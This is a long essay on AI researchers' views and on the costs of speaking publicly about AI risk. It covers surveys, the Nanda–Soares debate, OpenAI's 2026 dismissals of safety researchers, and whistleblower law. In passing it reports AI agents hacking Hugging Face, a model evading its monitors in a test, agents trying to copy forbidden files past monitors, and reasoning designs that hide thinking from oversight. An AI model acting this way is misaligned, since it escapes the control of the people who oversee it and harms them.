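The difference between 51% and 3.4% is mostly due to wording. UCL asked for a single biggest worry, while AI Impacts asked for a probability, and someone who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe may still worry more about fake news from day to day. When AI Impacts asked how concerned people were about various scenarios, the ranking was much like UCL's. Among respondents, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about the spread of false information, and 46% about powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

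Wording can also change the answers within one survey. AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2042. For a question about when every occupation could be automated, the forecast was a 50% chance by 2098.

Survey results also depend on who is asked. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, consulted 272 experts. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes them as specialists in assessing AI risk. The experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody takes further action. People often specialise in a risk because they already think it is serious, so this group is probably more worried than AI researchers in general. The study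 also used a much lower threshold for catastrophe, which included financial losses above $100 billion.

O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, which hides how uncertain they are. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate its methods. A bigger problem for learning about research priorities is that few survey questions involve a trade-off. In the AI Impacts survey, 72% wanted more safety research. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) had reported that 68% wanted safety prioritised more, up from 47% in a 2016 survey. But the 2021 paper described safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, which hardly anyone opposes. Respondents could agree without saying which other work should lose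 staff or chips.

Researchers are much more divided over pace. Asked which global speed of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% of AI Impacts' respondents chose faster, 29% the current speed and 34% slower. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported that in October 2026 nearly 40% of 103 researchers wanted development of the most advanced systems slowed. The margin of error for so small a sample is more than nine points either way, so opinion may not have changed. The American public seems keener on a slowdown. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported that 55% called it a good thing and 13% a bad thing in a September 2026 poll. But the public answered after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and AI Impacts' respondents answered long before that.

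### Guessing what colleagues think

Researchers may not know what their colleagues believe. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) tested this among people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements, then guessed what percentage of active NLP researchers would agree. The team analysed answers from 327 people, about 5% of those who had published at least two papers with the field's main association in the previous three years.

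| Statement | Average guess | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods can solve practically any important problem | 47% | 17% |
| The field should draw more on neighbouring disciplines | 53% | 82% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 65% | 88% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 58% | 72% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language | 49% | 51% |

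The errors affect what people work on. As Michael and colleagues point out, a junior researcher may avoid a topic she thinks important because she expects reviewers not to value it. A researcher who wanted to combine linguistics with machine learning in 2022 probably had many more sympathetic colleagues than she thought.

However, the averages may exaggerate how badly researchers misjudged their colleagues' views. Someone with no idea what her colleagues think will tend to guess about half, and many such guesses pull the average towards 50%. The average then overestimates support for unpopular views and underestimates it for popular ones, even if nobody holds a firm false belief. This would also explain why respondents did so well on whether models could understand language, where the true figure was 51%. More confident respondents did not guess more accurately. The few who were completely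 confident had the largest average error, about 21 points, though the differences between groups were small.

Correcting such an error may not change much either. Michael and colleagues asked why researchers did so little interdisciplinary work if 82% wanted more of it, and suggested that few people know how to get useful results that way. If they are right, a researcher who learns that her colleagues agree with her still needs a workable project.

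### How a majority can stay quiet

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many people privately hold a view but wrongly think few others share it. The NLP survey found a milder version, since the average respondent thought about half the field wanted more interdisciplinary work. The error could be much larger in a workplace where people rarely discuss a subject.

Suppose a lab has 100 staff, and 60 of them want it to move a tenth of its chips to safety research. Five say so openly, whatever anyone else thinks. The other 55 would speak only if they believed at least half the staff agreed. Each of them hears five people, adds herself, and concludes that about six in 100 want the change, which is far below 50, so she says nothing. The next day everybody hears the same five people, so nobody has reason to revise her estimate, and managers may well conclude that hardly anyone cares.

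Staff who realise that silence can hide support could still underestimate how much there is. If they assume that one supporter in four speaks, they multiply the five voices by four and get 20. They would have to assume that only one in ten speaks to reach an estimate of 50. The true figure is one in twelve, but they can't observe it. Five more voices might not be enough either, because the other 50 supporters would hear ten, multiply by four to get 40, and still keep quiet.

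A letter could change this if the names stay private until enough people have signed. Suppose someone the staff trust collects signatures privately, and promises to publish the letter if at least 50 people sign and to destroy the list if they don't. A supporter no longer has to guess what her colleagues think, because if too few sign, nobody else finds out that she did, and if the letter is published, at least half the staff have signed it. All 60 supporters can therefore sign, and everybody then learns that a majority wants the change.

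With a threshold of 50, the plan fails if more than ten of the 60 supporters never hear about the letter. A threshold of 20 would be easier to reach, but the letter might go out with only 20 names, and people who want half the staff behind them might refuse to sign. The plan also assumes that supporters are silent because they feel outnumbered. Someone who would fear dismissal even as one of 60 signatories won't sign, and managers can reject the request however many people sign it.

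### Private fears and public caution

Jacob Coxon claimed in his resignation post of September 2026 that many executives and leading researchers at the frontier labs choose their words carefully in public to sound reasonable, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private, according to Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*. Coxon had worked on the first stage of model training at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, so he was well placed to hear such conversations, though outsiders can't check them.

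The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* adds some qualifications. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he said he had not personally seen it compromise on safety to stay ahead of rivals. He also said that senior figures in the industry have acknowledged the possibility of human extinction on the record. If so, their public and private statements may differ more in tone than in content, though that could still mislead people. A listener who hears an executive calmly mention extinction between two product announcements may reasonably assume that the executive isn't very worried.

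Interviews by The New York Times with a dozen employees of AI companies, republished in The Irish Times, lend some support to Coxon's account. Nine people said that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gathered after the Hugging Face hack to discuss what to do. Many of those staff agreed that companies were building AI too quickly. Others talked in encrypted chats and at private dinners. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, said people had kept quiet in public because they feared seeming too alarmist or extreme.

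A dozen interviews can show that these conversations took place, but not how many employees shared the fears raised in them. Staff who thought the fears were overblown had less reason to attend a private dinner about them, or to talk to a reporter afterwards. The same selection could mislead employees. Everyone in a group chat that worried people set up may well share Coxon's fears, so a member could easily overestimate how many of their other colleagues do.

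Private remarks are not always more sincere than public ones. People exaggerate among friends and may play down their doubts in a group that shares a fear. If a researcher tells her friends that everyone is going to die and tells a conference that the risk is serious, her actual belief may be closer to what she told the conference.

A better test would be to ask the same employees, anonymously, what they think and what they have said in public. The big surveys can't replace this test. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably has too few researchers from frontier companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it draws on. Based on the existing evidence, some senior staff probably sound calmer in public than they feel, but we don't know how many.

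### What an outsider can infer from silence

Many researchers who stay silent aren't hiding fears. In the AI Impacts survey, 63% of respondents thought the current pace of AI progress or a faster one would be best, so most researchers who had never called for a slowdown probably didn't want one.

Others are unsure or have never thought about it. A quarter of UCL's respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that AGI is inevitable. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey, found that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. Experts who are silent because they have never encountered the arguments aren't hiding a view about them.

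Specialists in AI safety disagree about the risks and how to respond to them. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, interviewed 17 of them in 2023 and early 2024. Seven accepted to some degree the familiar story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Some thought the safety movement had been wrong to campaign for a pause. McLean also found that many of their ideas had never been written down and came up only in conversation, for example over lunch at a lab. He warned that interviewees who didn't express a view hadn't necessarily rejected it, because not every topic came up in every interview. Similarly, researchers who say nothing in public about a view don't necessarily reject it.

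How much an outsider can infer from a researcher's silence depends on how likely researchers with the view are to state it publicly. Suppose 340 of 1,000 researchers want slower development, the same share as in the AI Impacts survey, and the other 660 say nothing. If one in ten of the 340 speaks publicly, 306 stay silent. The silent group then has 966 members, and 32% of them want slower development. Learning that a researcher is silent should therefore lower the outsider's estimate of the chance that the researcher wants a slowdown only from 34% to 32%. But if eight in ten speak, only 68 of the 728 silent researchers want a slowdown, and the estimate should fall to 9%.

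An outsider therefore learns almost nothing when a lab researcher doesn't post about slowing down. She learns more if a legislator asks a lab's head of safety whether its tests are adequate and he changes the subject twice, because the audience had good reason to expect an answer. Even then, he may be following a lawyer's advice.

This makes premise 3 weaker for most individuals than it first appears. One person's silence on a question nobody has asked her misleads only those who mistake it for agreement. In the lab of 100, a sixth person speaking would also make almost no difference. The premise is much stronger for someone who evades a direct question or whose reassuring public remarks contradict what she tells colleagues. It is also much stronger for a group whose members could reveal a majority by speaking together.

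Outsiders can also get a distorted picture from the few who do speak. O'Donovan and colleagues think prominent voices make researchers seem more worried about extinction than they are, while Coxon thinks leaders at the labs seem less worried than they are. Both could be right, because the UCL respondents were mostly academics answering in 2024, and Coxon was describing senior people at two companies. A researcher who wants to correct the public picture should consider which views the public already hears. An academic who warns about biased software may add more to the debate than one more professor warning about extinction, but only if bias is what worries her most.

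### When to use a survey

A survey is better than individual statements for finding out how many people hold a view. It can include people with mild opinions or none, who rarely write essays, and respondents can stay anonymous. But it can't replace a statement from someone with special knowledge. If one engineer has seen an unpublished test in which a model evaded its monitors, her account is more informative than a thousand colleagues' ratings of how worried they are.

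Surveys work best in small groups where nearly everybody answers. If 80 of a lab's 100 staff respond and 50 of them favour a change, total support must be between 50 and 70. If only 20 respond and 15 are in favour, total support could be anywhere from 15 to 95. The UCL and AI Impacts surveys are much closer to the second case, since at most one in ten of the people invited took part. A staff group with a full list of employees could get a more reliable answer about its own lab than anyone can get about the whole field from either survey.

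Survey questions should resemble the decisions that somebody has to make. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security research for importance and tractability. Those ratings help a funder more than a general statement that safety matters. A lab's staff could also divide 100 imaginary chips among existing projects, so that giving more to one means giving less to another. Each person could then guess the average division, much as Michael and colleagues' respondents guessed levels of agreement, and comparing the guesses with the actual average would show whether the staff had misjudged one another.

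Surveys can also be slow. AI Impacts published its results 21 months after it asked the questions, and much had changed at the frontier labs by then. A five-minute poll every three months would be less thorough, but it could show within weeks whether an event such as the Hugging Face hack had changed people's minds.

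## What speaking can cost: influence at work, jobs and legal risk

In 2025 Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Nate Soares argued about whether a lab researcher who speaks publicly gives up more than she gains. They did so in the replies to a post by Bagiński and Buteau, which had asked safety researchers who would prefer a ban on AGI to say so publicly. Premise 4 of the argument is that speaking is worth more than what the researcher gives up by doing it, and Nanda thought this was false in his own case.

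### Nanda and Soares

Nanda expected a public statement either to go unnoticed or to attract attention, including from colleagues who resented the trouble it might cause the lab. He didn't expect labs to fire people for such remarks, because that would risk creating a martyr. He was more worried that senior managers would come to see safety researchers in general as troublemakers. He hoped to influence particular decision-makers, who could stop listening to him without taking any action he could point to.

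He also thought a ban was so unlikely politically that anyone willing to campaign for a policy should pick one with a better chance. He recommended that people who want to change minds inside a lab write a memo or comment in chat channels that the whole company reads. The colleagues who build more capable models read those channels, but most safety researchers have no public profile, so these colleagues don't know whether they have spoken publicly.

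Soares partly agreed. He thought a brave and honest attempt to change the lab's culture was probably better than a public statement for a little-known researcher. The two disagreed about researchers who already appear on podcasts or talk to journalists. Soares thought that listeners hear a cheerful expert discuss technical progress and conclude that scientists have the danger under control. Labs often say that AI is risky, but he thought outsiders notice that the labs don't ask governments to stop everyone, including them. Several elected officials had told him much the same thing.

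Nanda accepted that this was a real downside. He said people might draw false conclusions if they took his recent podcast interview as his full opinion. But he thought audiences should assume that anybody who represents a large company chooses their words carefully. Soares has the better case when a researcher talks at length about safety, because listeners can reasonably expect her to say so if she thinks the whole enterprise is too dangerous. His case is weaker for people who never give interviews, since hardly anyone draws conclusions from their silence.

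They then argued about what a lab may reasonably forbid. In Nanda's experience, large companies let staff speak to the press if they trust them not to cause an embarrassing headline. Someone who broke that trust would probably lose permission to give interviews, and might lose her job only if she continued after the company told her to stop. Soares had in mind a researcher who says in passing, in a friendly tone, that she thinks the world would do better to stop, and then returns to her technical work. He thought that if a lab withdrew her permission to speak over that, she would probably do more good somewhere else.

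He didn't suggest that she quit at the first warning. A press office might send one out of habit, and she could find out whether senior managers agreed by contesting it. Nanda replied that press staff are paid to protect the company's image, and that their decisions reveal little about the people who choose training methods. This is a good reason not to read much into a first warning, but a much weaker reason to discount a ban that senior managers have considered and upheld.

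They also disagreed about how many people would have to speak out to make a difference. Nanda said he would be shocked if more than 50 lab employees, out of thousands, publicly asked for everyone to stop. Even if half of all the labs' safety staff did so, he thought, the other half would disagree and outsiders would see only a muddle. Soares conceded that 50 might be hard to reach, but thought that 12 respected people inside one lab would be enough to make the view easier for their colleagues to express. Nanda was considering the effect on outsiders, and Soares the effect on colleagues. A legislator who knows that famous scientists are already on both sides may not care about 12 more names, but an engineer who eats lunch with three of the 12 would learn that she can hold the view and keep her friends.

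Some of the risk may be imaginary. One participant, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, recalled a vague fear of talking publicly, although in hindsight there was often nothing concrete to be afraid of. At one point this person was roughly indifferent about leaving OpenAI but still scared of doing anything that might get them fired. Another, who worked on capabilities at Anthropic, regularly told colleagues that the world's approach to AI was reckless and suffered little socially for it, but didn't expect the same at other labs. A researcher can judge her own risk better by asking what happened to the last few people who spoke out at her lab than by relying on a general impression of the industry.

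### Comparing the signal with the influence

Both men made the same comparison with different estimates. Let *V* be the good that a public statement does, *p* the chance that the speaker loses her influence inside the lab because of it, and *I* the good she would otherwise have done with that influence. If nothing else matters, she should speak publicly when *V* is greater than *p* × *I*.

Suppose a researcher's influence is worth 100 months of useful safety work. If she speaks alone, her statement is worth two months, but a 10% chance of losing her influence means an expected loss of ten. An internal memo worth three months, with a 1% chance of the same loss, would be a much better choice. These numbers are invented, but they lead to Nanda's conclusion.

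Now suppose she can sign a letter instead. The letter will do 2,000 months' worth of good if at least 500 people sign it and none if fewer do, and she thinks there is a 1 in 400 chance that her signature will decide whether it reaches 500. The expected value of signing is therefore five months' worth of good. A company can't easily sideline 500 people, so her own risk falls to perhaps 1%.

| | Speaking alone | Signing with many others |
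|---|---|---|
| Value of her statement or signature (*V*) | 2 months | 2,000 ÷ 400 = 5 months |
| Chance of losing her influence (*p*) | 10% | 1% |
| Value of her influence (*I*) | 100 months | 100 months |
| Expected loss (*p* × *I*) | 10 months | 1 month |
| Result | Loses 8 months | Gains 4 months |

The result for the lone speaker reverses if her influence is worth less than 20 months, or if the chance of losing it is below 2%. Researchers can easily overrate their own influence, because they remember the meeting where a manager took their advice and may never hear about the one where nobody mentioned it. Bagiński and Buteau suggested that anyone joining a lab to improve it should ask how surprised she would be if what she said influenced the company less than she had hoped. If she wouldn't be surprised at all, 100 months is too high a value for her influence.

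Seniority raises both the value of a public statement and the value of the influence it puts at risk. A famous research lead's statement might be worth 30 months and her influence at work 1,000, so at the same 10% risk she would lose 100 months on average to gain 30. She should speak alone only if her fame adds more to her public statement than her position adds to her influence at work, or if her position makes her safer.

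The formula omits effects on other people. If Nanda is right that managers judge safety researchers as a group, each of 20 colleagues might lose half a month of influence because of one person's statement, which adds ten months to the loss. But if the first person to speak keeps her job, speaking becomes easier for the next. The formula also omits the speaker's salary, shares and friendships, which affect how much she can be morally required to do even if they don't affect anybody's safety. And it counts only the good that speaking does, so it leaves out any duty of honesty.

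The July 2026 letter on pacing AI development is the closest thing to a test. Its website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), listed 1,171 signatories from frontier AI companies, over twenty times the number that would have shocked Nanda. But he was talking about people who would ask for everyone to stop, and this letter asked only for help in developing the tools to pace automated AI research. The blogger thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that people could sign even if they thought it was too early to slow anything down.

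Signing must also have been unusually safe, since an engineer doesn't risk much by signing a letter that her own chief executive has signed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, and so did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Gold reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter.

Signing the letter carried little risk, but a signature conveys less about a researcher's views than a personal statement does. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, one signatory at Google, Danny Sawyer, thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred planning to panic. A legislator who saw only his name on the list might well have taken him for a supporter of slowing down. The organisers partly solved this problem by letting signatories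 add personal comments, and 76 did. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in his that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow it down. A researcher who finds a letter too weak can sign it and add what she thinks, though the comment brings back some of the risk of speaking alone.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date. Two of the three had helped investigate how the company's agents hacked Hugging Face. The three wrote in a letter, described in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, that Wang had coined the term "pacing".

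All of them had spoken openly before. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi collected some of their earlier posts. Balesni had written that he worked at OpenAI and thought there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that the company allowed him to say so.

The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it to catch misbehaviour. In the summer, staff at several companies discussed new designs that could reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid this change.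 Balesni shared it in an OpenAI channel, and by August he and others had written their own similar proposal. He discussed this with a board member and a senior executive, which is close to the internal route that Nanda recommends.

On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's newest model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff suspected Greenblatt of passing on the information and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. On some of the phones they found chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with disappearing messages turned on. The dismissals followed a week later.

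OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement of 9 October, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in public and had nothing to do with their raising safety concerns. The company told the US public radio network NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the three had violated policies more than once. A spokeswoman said OpenAI hadn't approved Signal for such conversations, but that the researchers' use of it was not the only reason they were dismissed.

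The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal first. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which had hired Greenblatt to help study the hack. In a post quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (Indian Express, 2026), Korbak wrote that the only reason the company gave for firing him was how he had communicated with METR, and that it put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang says the company told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked for that access to be removed almost a year earlier, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. Greenblatt denies leaking to The Information.

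Both sides agree that the three had argued openly for more safety work and that OpenAI knew it. The company praised their willingness to challenge ideas. Both sides also agree that staff used Signal to talk to Greenblatt and that the company examined their phones. They disagree about whether any of the three gave away confidential information and why OpenAI dismissed them.

Both explanations could be partly true, because an employer can enforce a rule against critics that it ignores when others break it. Checking this would require knowing how OpenAI treated employees who used Signal with outsiders but had no complaints about safety. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to keep personnel files private, but by giving so few details it left its remaining staff unable to tell what they must avoid. In their open letter, the three asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations.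 Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reported that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak.

This fear can silence people even if OpenAI's account is true. Suppose a colleague thinks there is a 30% chance that the company was punishing safety advocacy, and that if it was, speaking out would carry an extra 10% risk for her. That adds three percentage points to her *p*. If her influence is worth 100 months, she expects to lose three more months, which is more than the value of the lone statement in the table.

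Earlier firings make the suspicion harder to dispel. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, though he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outsiders. In January 2026 it fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objection to a product launch. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that the company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, an accusation she denies. They add that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation. Outsiders can't prove the opposite either, and a company with thousands of staff will sometimes dismiss a critic for an unrelated reason.

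On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to ask OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to promise not to fire staff for sharing safety information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They also sent 11 sets of questions to be answered by 13 November. Among other things, they asked what the three had shared and whether the company had dismissed anyone else after that person raised safety concerns.

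Citing The New York Times, the House letter also says that two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face hack that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. An internal memo may pose little risk to its writer but also have little effect, so the case for Nanda's preference for internal channels depends on whether anybody acts on the warnings sent through them.

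The three had worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. That hasn't happened. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, which had hired Greenblatt by then.

### Non-disparagement terms and the right to warn

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he left because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and that the law offered Kokotajlo little protection.

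The agreement covered opinions as well as secrets. An employee who had signed it could have broken it by writing that OpenAI spent too little on safety research, even if she used only public information. The pressure was greatest on people who had stayed long enough to know the company well, because they had earned the most shares.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to create an anonymous way to report concerns to boards, regulators and independent experts, and to let staff raise concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after every other process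 has failed. Six of the 13 withheld their names. Nanda signed by name, so his later objection to public calls for a ban was not an objection to public speech in general.

Some of the company's current and former staff also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. In a letter to Altman that August, Senator Chuck Grassley wrote that the complaint alleged illegally restrictive non-disclosure agreements (Grassley, 2024). He was concerned that such agreements might stop employees from telling regulators things the law entitled them to report. OpenAI said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares and would not do so, whatever people had signed. But it could also exclude people from the private sales in which staff can turn their shares into cash, which gives shareholders a reason not to criticise it. Critics asked OpenAI to give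 up this power too, and it answered only by repeating its promise not to cancel shares.

### What whistleblower law protects

The signatories' main complaint about the law was that it protected people who report crimes and other violations, but many of the dangers they feared were legal. Legislators have since narrowed that gap in some places. The table compares two California laws and a European one with a bill that Congress has not passed.

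| Law | Who can use it | What they must report | Who can receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | Employees | A suspected violation of the law | Government agencies, managers |
| California's frontier AI act | Employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues |
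| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others | Breaches of EU law in listed areas, and of the AI Act | Employer, authorities, sometimes the public |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Employees and contractors of AI companies | Security vulnerabilities, violations of federal AI law, or a failure to respond to specific dangers | Federal government, among others |

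California's frontier AI act, SB 53, made the largest change for the labs. It protects someone who works on critical safety incidents if she has reasonable cause to believe that her employer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if the danger she reports isn't illegal. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also involve an AI system helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. An engineer who expects a model to injure 40 people would have to base her report on a violation of the law instead.

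It isn't clear how many employees the act covers. LawAI notes that it could cover anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team, and thinks courts may have to decide. The act doesn't protect contractors, who often test models for dangerous behaviour. Legislators removed them from the bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

If a lab retaliates against someone the act does cover, she has an advantage in court. Under the text published by FindLaw, she must show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons without the report. Large labs must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell the person each month what they have done about her report. The state can fine a lab only $10,000 for retaliation,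 so the threat of a lawsuit by the employee is likely to matter more.

The EU's directive covers more people and more ways of speaking. It protects contractors, job applicants and relatives who might suffer retaliation. LawAI thinks the protection for relatives could matter in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press, if she had already reported the breach and nobody took proper action, or if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. But she must still be reporting a breach of EU law.

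In the United States, federal protection for lab staff remains incomplete. Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to rush it through the Senate in September 2026, but *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (Legal 500, 2026) reported in November that it was still pending. Another bill could weaken existing protection. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a package that would, for three years, override state laws on how companies build AI models. One sponsor's office said federal rules would replace California's frontier safety law, among others. Employees might then have less protection than they have now, unless Congress wrote equivalent protection into the new rules.

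None of these laws protects an opinion about research priorities by itself. Suppose a researcher writes to California's attorney general that her lab should move a fifth of its chips to safety research. The whistleblower laws don't apply, because she has disclosed no danger or violation. They would apply if she wrote that the lab had published a promise to test every model before using it internally and had skipped the tests since June, because the lab must follow its published framework. If she told a newspaper the same thing, the California laws wouldn't protect her, because a newspaper isn't on either list of recipients.

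Many statements fall between these examples. An engineer might report that the lab's monitors missed 30 of 200 attempts by AI agents to copy forbidden files, and add that the lab should stop internal deployment until it fixes the monitors. Her finding may disclose a danger, but her recommendation is an opinion. She would be safer reporting the facts, with dates and numbers, to someone on the list and stating her recommendation separately.

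The OpenAI dismissals show how much depends on such details. Balesni took his proposal to an executive, and executives are on California's list. But his argument that companies should avoid an opaque design was mostly advice about future research, and a court might find that it disclosed no specific danger. The act would not protect his conversations with Greenblatt, because Greenblatt worked for neither OpenAI nor the government. If a court found that one of the three had made a protected report, OpenAI would need strong evidence that it would have dismissed that person anyway.

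California has a different law that may help someone who is only expressing an opinion. Its Labor Code forbids employers from controlling employees' political activity or threatening to fire them for it, and the state Supreme Court has interpreted political activity broadly enough to include campaigning for a cause. A researcher who signs a petition asking Congress to slow AI development has a reasonable claim to that protection, but her claim is much weaker if she tells a conference that her employer's research plan is foolish. The law would not protect her in either case if she revealed trade secrets.

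### Academics, grantees and officials

A tenured professor can say, with little fear for her job, that her field neglects deception by models. Almost nobody at a lab has that protection. But a professor who studies large models may depend on a company for access or computing credits, which the company can withdraw. Her students and postdocs share that risk without tenure. If her paper criticises a company that a student co-author hopes to join, she might first ask whether the student wants to be named.

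In the United States, public employees also have a constitutional protection that private companies' staff lack. In 1968 the Supreme Court held that a school board had violated the freedom of speech of Marvin Pickering, a teacher, by dismissing him for a letter to a newspaper. Part of his letter expressed an opinion about priorities, criticising how the board divided money between education and athletics. Courts have since weighed a public employee's interest in speaking against the employer's interest in running its services.

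This helps a professor at a state university more than one at a private university, whose freedom depends on her contract. It gives officials only limited protection, because in 2006 the Court ruled that the Constitution doesn't protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. A government scientist may have a constitutional claim if she is punished for writing in a newspaper that her agency funds too little research on monitoring AI agents, but not if she is punished for writing the same in a memo her job requires. The law therefore gives officials the opposite incentive from the one Nanda describes, although a memo may still annoy fewer people.

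The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 separately protects most federal civil servants who expose illegality, waste or corruption. Since 2012 it has explicitly excluded mere disagreement with a lawful policy decision. A covered official is therefore protected if she reports evidence that her superiors broke the law, wasted money on a large scale or created a serious danger to the public, but not if she reports only that they chose a different research programme from the one she preferred.

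Grantees have the least formal protection, because a foundation can decline to renew a researcher's grant without explaining why. The Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew support from a researcher over public statements the researcher had made, and the case was unusual mainly because people found out about it. One funder provides more than half of philanthropic giving to AI safety, so a grantee who publicly disputes that funder's priorities may have few others to turn to. Federal law protects employees of organisations that receive US government grants if they report serious mismanagement or danger connected with the grant, but it doesn't require an agency to keep funding someone who thinks the agency's programme is a mistake.

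Funders could reduce this risk at little expense. A foundation could promise not to count public disagreement with its priorities against an applicant, and have someone outside the grant team hear complaints. It would still have to judge the quality of proposals, so a critic whose proposal was rejected might still suspect retaliation. Longer grants would also help, since a researcher with three years of secure funding risks less by speaking out than one whose grant is about to end.

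### The antitrust suit

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

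US antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade. If four bakeries agree to bake less bread to raise the price, they break the law even if each claims to be worried about its customers' health. The subscribers argue that AI companies harm customers in a similar way if they agree to improve their products more slowly. To win, they would have to prove that the companies agreed to this. Four executives who each say that slower development would be wise may only share an opinion, but a court can treat public statements as evidence of an agreement if other facts point to one.

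The suit is therefore a poor reason for an individual researcher to keep quiet. She doesn't decide how fast her company develops models, and she doesn't enter into an agreement by writing that the whole field should slow down. The July letter carries even less legal risk in one respect, because it was addressed to the US government. Under a Supreme Court doctrine from the 1960s, competitors who jointly ask the government to act generally don't violate antitrust law by asking, even if the action would restrict competition.

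The suit may still affect her indirectly. Company lawyers who fear that a plaintiff will read staff messages in court could tell everyone to avoid the subject. A cautious manager might then apply that advice to a talk that poses no legal risk. She could ask the lawyers whether they object to her sharing her opinion or only to her discussing release dates with a rival.

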